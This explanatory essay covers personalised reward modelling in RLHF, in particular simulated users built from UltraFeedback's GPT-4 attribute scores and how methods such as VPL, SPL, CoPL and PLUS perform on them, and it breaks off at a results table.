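# Simulated users built from UltraFeedback scores, and what they show about hidden types in human preference data

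## Preference data, reward models and hidden types of rater

Preference data are records of which of two answers someone liked better, and companies that build chatbots use them to teach language models how to respond. Because people like different answers, some researchers are trying to build models that adapt to differences between users. Much of this work is tested on simulated users, whose tastes the researchers have fixed in advance. Many of these simulated users are built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Success with simulated users carries over to people only if people differ from one another in the same way, which is hard to establish.

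A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater picked. The rater may be a person, a language model or a fixed rule. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. In response to a prompt about who was president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't show how strong the preference was, or whether the name or the cautious advice decided it. Developers accept this limited information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

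A reward model turns the labels into scores. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach a component that outputs one number for each prompt and answer. They then train it so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

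Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 0, a rater prefers A with probability 0.88. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Rewards of 12 and 10 would also give 0.88, since only the gap enters the formula, so no number of labels can determine the absolute level of the rewards. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, so it also picks up the reward model's errors about what people want.

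### Pooling raters who disagree

The formula contains one reward function. As Liu and colleagues point out, applying it to a whole dataset assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences and disagree only by chance. A pooled model is a reward model fitted this way to all the raters' labels together, without information on who gave which label.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two groups of users, one that wants detailed answers and one that wants concise ones. As an invented example, suppose the detailed answer is worth 2 more than the concise one to everyone in the first group and 2 less to everyone in the second. The first group then picks the detailed answer 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the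 labels split evenly and the pooled model gives both answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent. If the first group makes up 70% of raters, 65% of the labels favour the detailed answer. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then about 0.63, a mild preference for detail that no rater has.

A population of identical raters, each with a gap of 0.63, would produce the same 65%. If each rater gave only one anonymous label, nobody could tell the two populations apart on this pair of answers. Telling them apart requires several labels per rater and a record of which labels came from the same rater.

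When groups of raters differ in size, a reward model trained on all of them tends to reflect the larger group's preferences. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, therefore treats a model trained on mixed data as a model of the majority, and trains a further copy on the minority's labels, which it can do because its training data include group membership. The imbalance may be large in practice. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) inferred the preferences of 5,000 people in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from what each person wrote. It found that 77.1% favoured structured answers and 9.1% favoured free-form, casual ones. The analysis sorted people into categories by design, so it is not evidence that the population divides into these types.

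Group membership is one example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10, showing it produces an average benefit of 1.2 units per customer, even though four in five labels go against it.

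Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in such cases, given unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. This long-established voting rule scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The resulting ranking sometimes agrees with the ranking by average benefit, for instance when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but it need not. They also proved that a better algorithm would not solve this problem in general, because comparisons alone, however many, cannot always determine which answer has the higher average benefit.

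Hidden context can be something other than the type of rater, such as the day of the week, a lapse of attention or the instructions the raters received. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has one part in which raters chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. Merging the parts without recording which comparisons came from which makes the data look as if two groups of raters disagreed, although the difference comes from the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on each part and on both, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

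They also built a detector, a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used the spreads to compute the share of variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share is good evidence that the inputs are missing something, but it doesn't show what.

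The hypothesis of hidden types is much more specific: each rater belongs to one of a small number $K$ of unobserved groups whose members share a reward function, so the single $r$ of the pooled model becomes $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K$. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use such types to model differing preferences in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They show that if one chatbot must serve everybody, it does best by maximising the average reward across types, and that finding this average takes more information about the raters than standard preference data contain. Poddar and colleagues instead give each user a different reward function. Their method infers a hidden variable from a few of a user's labels and makes the reward depend on it. The variable is continuous, so the method does not strictly require types, though they count it as a success that users with divergent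 preferences end up in separable regions of its space.

Research of this kind is part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and perspectives differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models that give each answer about as often as a given population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a classification that groups personalised reward models with steering.

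### Three claims about raters

Talk of hidden types tends to bundle together three claims that need separate evidence.

The stability claim is that raters differ from one another in lasting ways. For example, people who lean towards short answers this week will still lean that way next month, on other prompts. The types claim is that these differences fall into a few distinct groups rather than along a continuum. The assignment claim is that the types are recoverable, meaning that the labels collected are enough to place a given rater in the right group with a known rate of error.

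Sleep timing is one way people differ stably without falling into types. Fischer, Lombardi and colleagues (2017), in *Chronotypes in the US*, used diaries from a national survey to calculate the midpoint of weekend sleep for 53,689 Americans. The midpoints ranged from midnight to 9:53 a.m. and roughly followed a bell curve. A quarter of people had midpoints before 2:24, half between 2:24 and 4:15, and a quarter later than that. The curve has a single peak in the middle, among people who are neither "larks" nor "owls".

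Yet the differences persist. *Intraindividual Variability and Temporal Stability of Mid-Sleep on Free and Workdays* (Lenneis, Das-Friebel and colleagues, 2020) used data on Estonian adults who filled in the same sleep questionnaire twice, up to five years apart. Their sleep midpoints on free days correlated at 0.66 between the two questionnaires. Somebody could split the bell curve at its median, call one half larks and the other half owls, and find that the labels predicted bedtimes years later, even though the two types were an artefact of the split. A person with a midpoint of 3:15 would share a label with someone at 0:30 but not with someone at 3:45.

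A study can also report "subtypes" without showing that people fall into separate groups. *Latent brain subtypes of chronotype reveal unique behavioral and health profiles*, a study of 27,030 participants in the UK Biobank health database, reports five subtypes of chronotype, the technical term for a person's sleep timing. Each subtype is a pattern of covariation between brain measurements and chronotype, and people can vary along all five patterns without forming five separate clusters.

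Some human differences do come in types. When people are asked which hand they use for everyday tasks, most are strongly right-handed, a smaller number are strongly left-handed, and few fall in between. The distribution depends on the measure, though, since timing people as they move pegs with each hand gives a different result from asking them which hand they prefer.

Psychologists have tested for types across many traits and have mostly found continua. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, gathered 317 findings from 183 articles on personality and mental disorder, and findings of a continuum outnumbered findings of categories five to one. All 317 came from studies that simulated data with and without categories and measured which simulation the real data resembled more. Studies that skipped this comparison reported categories far more often, and Haslam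 and colleagues conclude that many of those earlier categories were spurious.

Tastes in chatbot answers are not personality traits, so the five-to-one ratio cannot simply be carried over to them. Shopping is perhaps a closer comparison. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) compares six statistical models of consumer taste, including one with discrete types and one with tastes spread along bell curves. No model was best in every case, but three of the newer ones, including a blend of several bell curves, typically outperformed these two. Preferences may therefore fall into discrete types, but that is a poor default assumption.

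Even if the types are real, there may be too little data to assign raters to them correctly. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite tastes and a reward gap of 2, one label on a detailed-versus-concise pair identifies the rater's group correctly 88% of the time, and the majority of three such labels does so 96% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, the majority of three labels is correct only 68% of the time, and reaching 96% takes about fifty labels. Labels on pairs where the groups agree don't help identify a rater's group.

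People also vary from one occasion to the next. When Lenneis and colleagues tracked 111 British students for two weeks, about half of the variation in daily sleep midpoints lay within individuals, so a single night's midpoint is fairly weak evidence of which student it came from. The answers people prefer probably vary in a similar way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) observes that a user may want one kind of reply while idly exploring a subject and another before an important decision. With only a handful of labels from one sitting, we couldn't separate the effect of the person from that of the occasion.

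Real people clearly disagree about answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who differed widely in the values they preferred an answer to express, even within the United States. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Stable types of rater could produce that much disagreement, but so could a continuum of preferences, or ambiguous prompts that the same people would judge differently on another day. The data that would help to separate these explanations are often missing because the major public datasets, according to Xu and colleagues, either use a single rater per example or merge several raters' labels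 into one.

Simulated users seem to offer a way round the shortage. A researcher can generate as many labels as the method needs, and knows every rater's true type because they assigned it. But the researcher also decides in advance how many types there are, how much they differ and whether a rater ever labels out of line with their type. Which of the three claims can a test on simulated users support?

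## How simulated users are built from UltraFeedback scores

Many simulated users are built from the scores in UltraFeedback. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers outside the large companies had only small or narrow collections of preference labels. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (2024), Cui, Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters. They wanted data for training a single reward model for everybody, but other researchers later reused the scores to create simulated users with conflicting preferences.

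### Four scores for every answer

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 from each of two collections of prompts that language models had written. The rest came from FLAN, a large set of standard language tasks, and from two sets of questions that test truthfulness. The questions in one set invite common misconceptions, and those in the other rest on false assumptions.

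For each instruction, UltraFeedback drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write one answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. To make the answers more varied, UltraFeedback also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow. There were principles for each of the four attributes that GPT-4 later scored, so they probably caused some of the variation in the scores.

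GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on the four attributes. Instruction-following is how closely an answer follows the prompt's instructions. Truthfulness means the answer is consistent with the prompt, the facts and itself. Honesty means it expresses doubt where the model lacks knowledge. Helpfulness means it gives a useful and correct solution. These definitions overlap, since a factual mistake can lower an answer's scores for both helpfulness and truthfulness. An answer can still score high on one attribute and low on another. For example, a lucky guess stated with full confidence might deserve 5 for truthfulness and 2 for honesty.

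GPT-4 followed written standards for each score and had to explain its ratings. It scored all four answers to an instruction in one prompt, because Cui and colleagues worried that its standards would otherwise shift between runs. Scoring them together also suits simulated users, who only choose between answers to the same instruction. The dataset has 255,864 answers and over a million scores.

Cui and colleagues split quality into four attributes to make GPT-4's task less ambiguous. When they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, they averaged the four scores into one. Used this way, the scores are parts of one rater's judgement.

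### One attribute per user

To make UltraFeedback-P (the P stands for "personalised"), Poddar and colleagues simulate attribute raters, users who each rank answers by their score on a single attribute instead of the average of all four. The two-user version, UF-P-2, has a helpfulness rater and an honesty rater. The four-user version, UF-P-4, adds an instruction-following rater and a truthfulness rater.

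A rater's label on a pair of answers goes to whichever answer has the higher score on that rater's attribute. As an invented example, suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives a confident, detailed plan for storing and reheating it. Answer B is shorter, gives a range of days and mentions that official advice varies. GPT-4 might score them like this:

| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B | Label from the rater who uses this attribute |
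|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 | A |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 | B |
| Instruction-following | 4 | 4 | None (tie) |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 | B |

GPT-4 judged the two answers once, and its judgement produces three conflicting labels. With the original averaging, B would win by 4.25 to 4.

These labels are deterministic, unlike those in the Bradley–Terry model, which depend partly on chance. The helpfulness rater always picks A here, and would do the same if A's lead were one point instead of two.

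### The disagreement filter

In many pairs, one answer is better on every attribute, so the raters all prefer it. Poddar and colleagues remove these pairs with a disagreement filter, which works differently in the two versions of the dataset.

For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues keep only the pairs on which the two raters choose opposite answers, dropping agreements and ties. The rice pair stays because the helpfulness rater picks A and the honesty rater picks B. Poddar and colleagues count 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, about one per instruction, and about 4,000 remain for each rater after filtering.

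For UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues first drop the pairs on which all four raters agree. They then drop from each rater's data the pairs on which that rater has a tie. The rice pair therefore stays in three raters' data but is removed from the instruction-following rater's. The honesty and truthfulness raters both choose B, so this pair can't help a model tell those two raters apart.

The filter for UF-P-4 is also looser. If one answer scores higher on helpfulness and honesty but lower on instruction-following, UF-P-2 excludes the pair because its two raters agree, while UF-P-4 keeps it because the instruction-following rater disagrees. About 7,500 pairs per rater remain in UF-P-4.

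Poddar and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which a model could succeed only by fitting conflicting preferences. Their simpler dataset, Pets, shows how shared preferences can hide a model's failure to do this. It has two groups of users who both like birds best and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The groups disagree on only one of the six possible comparisons, so a model that ignores who is choosing can still score well by getting the other five right. Poddar and colleagues therefore made one version of Pets with all six comparisons and another with only dogs against cats. UF-P-2 is built like the second version, with only comparisons on which its users disagree.

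### Context sets

The reward model infers which rater it is predicting from a context set, a few pairs that already carry that rater's labels. Poddar and colleagues set aside a small pool of pairs to draw from, with 100 pairs in their experiments with the language model GPT-2 and 16 in those with the larger Llama 2. For each new pair whose label the model must predict, they draw pairs from the pool and attach the rater's labels. They draw eight pairs in UF-P-2 and a random number between two and eight in UF-P-4.

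Each data point consists of a context set, a new prompt, two answers to it and the rater's choice between them. During training, the same labelled pair appears four or eight times, each time with a different context set. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential for training the model to use the context.

They compare the pool to a fixed survey from which a company could ask each new user a few questions, then adapt its chatbot to the answers. They also hope to replace the survey with preferences inferred from ordinary conversation. The disagreement filter also helps the survey by removing pairs that reveal nothing about the rater. Every question in UF-P-2 divides the two raters, but a question in UF-P-4 may divide only some of the raters, so a short context set can leave the rater's attribute unclear.

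### The precedent

Poddar and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, who merged the two parts of HH-RLHF. Neither mixed dataset shows which standard produced each label. In HH-RLHF, people made the labels, and they judged helpfulness and harmlessness on different comparisons. In UltraFeedback-P, however, GPT-4's scores determine all the labels, and two simulated users can give opposite labels to the same pair.

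The purpose of the mixture also changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues were studying pooled models and testing their detector, so they needed data that they knew contained hidden context, which a deliberate mixture provides. Poddar and colleagues use their mixture to test whether a model can identify each user's preferences and adapt to them, although a mixture can test this only for the kinds of preferences that went into it.

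### Larger populations

UF-P-2 contains two users with thousands of labels each, whereas a real chatbot has many users who each give a few labels at most. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) adapted UltraFeedback-P to look more like the chatbot case. They created 10,000 users and divided them evenly among the attributes. Each user labels eight pairs when there are two attributes and 16 when there are four, since four attributes leave more possibilities to distinguish. In another version, the number of labels per user varies at random, from 1 to 15 with two attributes and from 1 to 31 with four.

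The users draw their pairs from a set of 25,993, so two users with eight labels each have about a 1 in 400 chance of having labelled a pair in common. To detect that they share a taste, a model has to connect them through other users whose labels overlap with theirs, as the method proposed by Choi and colleagues does.

The 10,000 users have only two or four reward functions between them. In the two-attribute population, 5,000 users choose by helpfulness and 5,000 by honesty. Users in the same group differ only in which pairs they happened to receive, and would label the same pairs identically.

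Choi and colleagues also filter less strictly than Poddar and colleagues did. They made both populations from the pairs in UF-P-4, so their two-attribute version, unlike the original UF-P-2, includes pairs on which its two groups agree. Accuracy figures for "UF-P-2" from different papers can therefore come from quite different tests.

### Users who care about several attributes

Someone who values honesty presumably also cares whether an answer is useful. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, allow for this by having each user in their version of UF-P-4 value a subset of the four attributes. One user might want both helpfulness and honesty, while another puts instruction-following above everything else. There are 15 possible non-empty subsets. Like Poddar and colleagues, they remove the pairs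 on which all users agree.

A more flexible design gives each attribute a weight. Suppose that a user gives weight $w$ to helpfulness and $1-w$ to honesty, and picks the answer with the higher weighted sum. For the rice example, the two sums are:

$$\text{A: } 5w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 2w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 3w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 2w$$

The user picks A whenever $w$ is above 0.5. The two raters in UF-P-2 correspond to $w = 1$ and $w = 0$, so they split evenly on this pair. A population with weights spread uniformly from 0 to 1 would split evenly too.

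The two populations would split differently on other pairs. If one answer leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 3 on honesty, only users with $w$ above 0.75 pick it. That is a quarter of the uniform population, but half of a population made up of two equal groups at the extremes. Labels on pairs with many different score gaps could therefore, in principle, distinguish two types from a continuum. UF-P-2 contains only the two extremes, so testing a model on it does not require the model to make that distinction.

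*PersonalLLM* (2024), another benchmark with simulated users, uses continuous weights, but applies them to the scores of ten existing reward models instead of UltraFeedback's four attributes. It draws each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are random and add up to one. The distribution's concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the weights tend to be.

With only two scores, for example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1, about 81% of users put more than 90% of their weight on one score, and the population looks much like two types. If $\alpha$ is 1, every split is equally likely. If $\alpha$ is 10, about 93% of users give each score between 30% and 70% of the weight, so most users want a similar balance. By choosing $\alpha$, whoever builds the population therefore decides how closely it resembles a set of distinct types.

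Some researchers keep UltraFeedback's prompts and answers but discard GPT-4's scores. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight publicly available reward models as simulated users, and each user's preferred answer is the one its model scores higher. The researchers chose the models but didn't specify the users' preferences, which differ because of how other people trained the models. Other simulated users are persona raters, language models told to choose as a described person would, such as the 84 role-played users in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025).

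### Why researchers use simulated users, and how often

Poddar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had to create their own data because realistic preference data from diverse users "do not yet exist at scale". They called testing on more realistic data from diverse groups an important next step.

Some data of the right kind did exist, so their complaint was about its scale. Their paper cites PRISM, which had appeared earlier that year and covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. But each participant had at most six conversations, mostly on topics they chose, whereas the two raters in UF-P-2 both label the same set of about 4,000 pairs. In 2025, Nam and colleagues, who were among the first to report how well reward models predict choices in PRISM, still described large human datasets as limited. The shortage is a good reason to build simulated users, but it isn't evidence that people resemble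 them.

It is hard to say how common the practice is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics available by mid-October 2026. They found that 29 had both a clear pluralistic aim and a defined human population to check it against, such as the people of a country or a demographic group. They placed five others in a category for preference groups that a method infers or defines for itself.

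Some of the 41 works outside the 29 are not simulations. PRISM is one of these, left out of the 29 because it doesn't specify which pluralistic aim it serves. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a neighbouring field and include only some of it. They cite Poddar and colleagues' paper but don't count it among the 70. They caution that their figures describe only the works they collected, so we can't tell from their review what share of research relies on attribute raters.

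*Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) still tests personalised reward models on simulated users, with UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM as its datasets. Its UF-P-2 has about 4,200 labelled pairs per rater, close to the original figure. Its UF-P-4 has about 4,350 per rater, well below the 7,500 that Poddar and colleagues reported, so papers that follow the same method may not be using the same data.

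## How well reward models do on these simulated users

Published gains from personalising a reward model to UltraFeedback raters range from zero to 29 percentage points. The largest gain comes from variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in the same paper as UltraFeedback-P. Three later groups compared their own methods with VPL on their own versions of the data and found VPL little or no better than a pooled model.

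### How VPL infers a user

VPL gives the reward model a second input, $z$, a list of numbers that stands for the rater. The list has 512 numbers in the experiments with GPT-2 and 1,024 in those with Llama 2. The Bradley–Terry rule stays the same, except that both rewards now depend on $z$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

To predict a rater's choice between two new answers, the model goes through four steps.

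1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and answer in the context set into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. A small network takes the two vectors from each labelled pair, with the preferred answer marked, and produces one vector for the pair.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair, combines the pair vectors. It outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every number in $z$, and the model draws $z$ from the resulting bell curves.
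4. Another network takes $z$ together with the vector for a new answer and outputs a reward. It does the same for the other answer, and the gap between the two rewards gives the probability.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the encoder, which never receives the name of the rater's attribute. If a rater's context set contains several choices of a hedged answer over a confident one, the encoder has to learn during training that such choices go together and should be recorded in $z$.

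Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over raters, context sets and new pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log p(y \mid A, B, z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the context set, $y$ is the rater's label on the new pair, and $q(z \mid C)$ is the distribution the encoder outputs. The prior $p(z)$ is a default distribution for $z$ before the model receives any labels.

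The first term measures how well the model predicts the rater's choice. If the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.9, the term is −0.105, and at 0.5 it is −0.693. When two raters choose opposite answers to the same prompt, the model can predict both choices well only by using $z$, because everything else in its input is the same.

The second term penalises moving $z$ away from the prior. With a standard bell curve as the prior, each number in $z$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$ to the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, 0.5 when the mean moves to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1, and about 1.8 when the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. The encoder should therefore depart from the prior only when the context set contains information that improves predictions.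 The penalty also discourages the encoder from memorising individual context sets, and it lets a wide spread in $z$ be read as uncertainty about who the rater is.

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels, which is why the method's name includes "variational". Poddar and colleagues list a weight of 0.0001 for Pets and 0.0 for UltraFeedback-P.

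With a weight of zero, the penalty has no effect, so nothing keeps $z$ near the prior. Training will probably shrink the spread of $z$ towards zero, because random variation in $z$ doesn't help prediction. The model is then effectively an ordinary network that turns a few labels into a description of the rater. The UltraFeedback results are evidence that such a network can work, but not evidence for the variational part of VPL, and the spread of $z$ in these models may not reflect uncertainty about the rater.

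### The 2024 results

Poddar and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the rater's preferred answer the higher reward. On UF-P-2, with GPT-2 as the language model, the pooled model scored 49.84% and VPL 74.75%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' detector, which has no information about the rater, scored 49.57%. On UF-P-4, the pooled model scored 53.48%, the detector 52.92% and VPL 61.49%. These scores are averages over three training runs. In a single run with Llama 2 on UF-P-2, the pooled model scored 47.17% and VPL 76.41%.

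The pooled model scores as it does on UF-P-2 because the disagreement filter leaves only pairs that the two raters label in opposite ways. VPL's score shows that eight labels were usually enough to tell the helpfulness rater from the honesty rater. When Poddar and colleagues plotted $z$, the two raters' values formed separate clusters.

A control experiment gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remained. It kept only the honesty rater's labels from UF-P-4, so the models did not have to infer who was choosing. The experiment was meant to check that VPL does no harm when everybody has the same preferences, and it did none here: the pooled model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. Both models still got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong, so GPT-4's honesty scores are hard to predict from the text even when there is only one rater.

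VPL came close to this level with two raters, although the pairs were different. With four raters it fell more than 15 points short. The other three attributes may be harder to predict than honesty, but the shorter and less informative context sets in UF-P-4 probably contributed too.

In another test, Poddar and colleagues trained VPL as usual and then flipped some labels in the context sets. VPL still beat the pooled model with a quarter of the labels flipped, and longer context sets made it more robust. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about the rater, and VPL did no better than the pooled model. This is good evidence that VPL's advantage came from the context set.

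The result with a quarter of the labels flipped is less impressive than it may sound, because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose two raters always choose opposite answers, and each of eight labels has a 25% chance of being flipped. A majority of the labels still matches the right rater in 89% of cases, and another 9% are ties. If a person wants different things on different occasions, the errors within one sitting would all point the same way, and more labels from that sitting would not cancel them.

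### Posterior collapse

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that VPL often stops using $z$. This is posterior collapse, a known failure of variational autoencoders, on which VPL is based. The encoder outputs the same distribution whatever the context set contains, and the reward network doesn't use it, so VPL behaves like a pooled model.

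They suggest two causes. Compressing several long texts and labels into one vector is difficult, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns to predict without it. The network can also predict many labels from the new prompt and answers alone. Once $z$ contributes nothing to prediction, returning it to the prior avoids the penalty.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the numbers in $z$ whose means vary by more than a small threshold across context sets. They trained VPL with the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, at KL weights of 0.0000003, 0.000003 and 0.00003. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either model at any of these weights. Its accuracy was around 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

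The results on UF-P-2 are harder to explain. VPL collapsed completely at the smallest weight with both language models, yet at the middle weight about 90% of its units were active. If the penalty had outweighed the prediction term, the collapse should have been worst at the largest weight. The penalties were also tiny. Even if each of the 1,024 numbers in $z$ added 0.5 to the divergence, the total penalty at the smallest weight would be 0.00015, compared with a prediction loss of 0.693 for a coin flip. A penalty that small can push $z$ back to the prior only if $z$ was hardly improving the predictions.

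Active units don't guarantee a useful $z$ either. With the 8-billion-parameter model on UF-P-2, VPL had 91% of its units active at the middle weight and scored 62.66%, while the pooled model scored 62.59%. The values of $z$ differed from one context set to the next, but the differences didn't help predict choices. They may, for example, have reflected the topics of the context pairs instead of the rater's taste.

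Kim and Kim did not test a weight of zero, the value used in 2024, so their experiments don't show whether the original configuration would collapse on their data. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, 2026) observed the same problem outside language models, when they used VPL to learn preferences about simulated robots and vehicles in tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

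### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim propose a remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), based on an experiment on Pets. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair of a user's context set to create an imaginary user with the opposite taste. In a run where VPL worked, the swap reversed the sign of the means in $z$ and left the spreads unchanged, but it changed nothing in a run where VPL had collapsed.

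SPL trains the encoder to show the first pattern. It adds a guidance loss to the objective:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \cos(m, m')\big] + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big[1 - \cos(v, v')\big]$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the means and log-variances for the real context set, and $m'$ and $v'$ are those for the swapped one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when the swap exactly reverses the direction of the means and preserves the direction of the log-variances. A collapsed encoder, which gives the same output for both sets, cannot bring the loss to zero. The constant $\eta$ weights the second part of the loss.

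After the encoder, SPL applies two further transformations to $z$ that reshape its bell curve into a more flexible distribution. Information that reverses under the swap controls how far they shift $z$, and information that stays the same controls how much they stretch it. The reward network then uses $z$ to rescale and shift the answer's vector, instead of just receiving $z$ alongside it, so $z$ can have a larger effect when the signal about the rater is clearer.

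With the 8-billion-parameter model, SPL scored 63.71% on UF-P-2, about one point above both VPL and the pooled model. On UF-P-4, SPL scored 62.21%, compared with 57.14% for VPL and 57.40% for the pooled model, and 96% of SPL's units were active.

Kim and Kim also tested SPL on UF-P-4 with parts of it removed. With the larger model, the guidance loss alone did not prevent VPL from collapsing, and accuracy was 57.18%. The reshaping step alone raised accuracy to 59.10%, and combining it with either of the other two parts raised it to about 62.1%. The guidance loss seems central to the method but was dispensable with this model, although the reshaping step also relies on swapped context sets. With the smaller model, removing the guidance loss lowered accuracy by three points.

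SPL's advantage over the pooled model depends heavily on how many labels each rater supplies. With only two to four labelled pairs per rater, the smaller model scored 58.12% with SPL, about one point above the pooled model. With the usual eight pairs, the lead was four and a half points.

The swap also happens to suit UltraFeedback raters. In UF-P-2 as originally filtered, reversing all of the helpfulness rater's labels gives exactly the honesty rater's labels, so the imaginary opposite is the other user in the dataset, whereas a real person's reversed choices might not match anyone's.

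### Two other ways to represent a user

VPL and SPL process one context set at a time. CoPL, which Choi and colleagues designed for 10,000 users with a few labels each, also learns from the connections between users. Each user and each answer is a point in a network, with positive links from users to the answers they preferred and negative links to the answers they rejected.

Each user and each answer starts with a random vector. Over four rounds, each user's vector is updated with information from the answers linked to that user, and each answer's vector with information from the users linked to it. Two users who never labelled the same pair can therefore end up with similar vectors. Training adjusts the process until the match between a user's vector and an answer's vector predicts the labels. This stage doesn't use the text of the answers.

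A language model then learns to score text for each user. It has one set of extra weights for all users and eight specialised sets, and the user's vector determines which of the eight it applies. For a new user, CoPL averages the vectors of existing users who preferred some of the same answers, counting those whose predicted choices match the new user's labels more heavily.

PLUS, from Nam and colleagues, replaces the vector with a description in words. A language model, the summariser, reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a summary of under 50 words. The reward model takes this summary as input when it scores an answer. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict labels using the current summaries, then the summariser is trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that help the reward model predict correctly.

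The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out pairs. Both groups also trained a model that was given each user's true attributes. Choi and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and Nam and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Reward model | Choi and colleagues, two attributes | Choi and colleagues, four attributes | Nam and colleagues, UF-P-2 | Nam and colleagues, UF-P-4 |
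|---|---|---|---|---|
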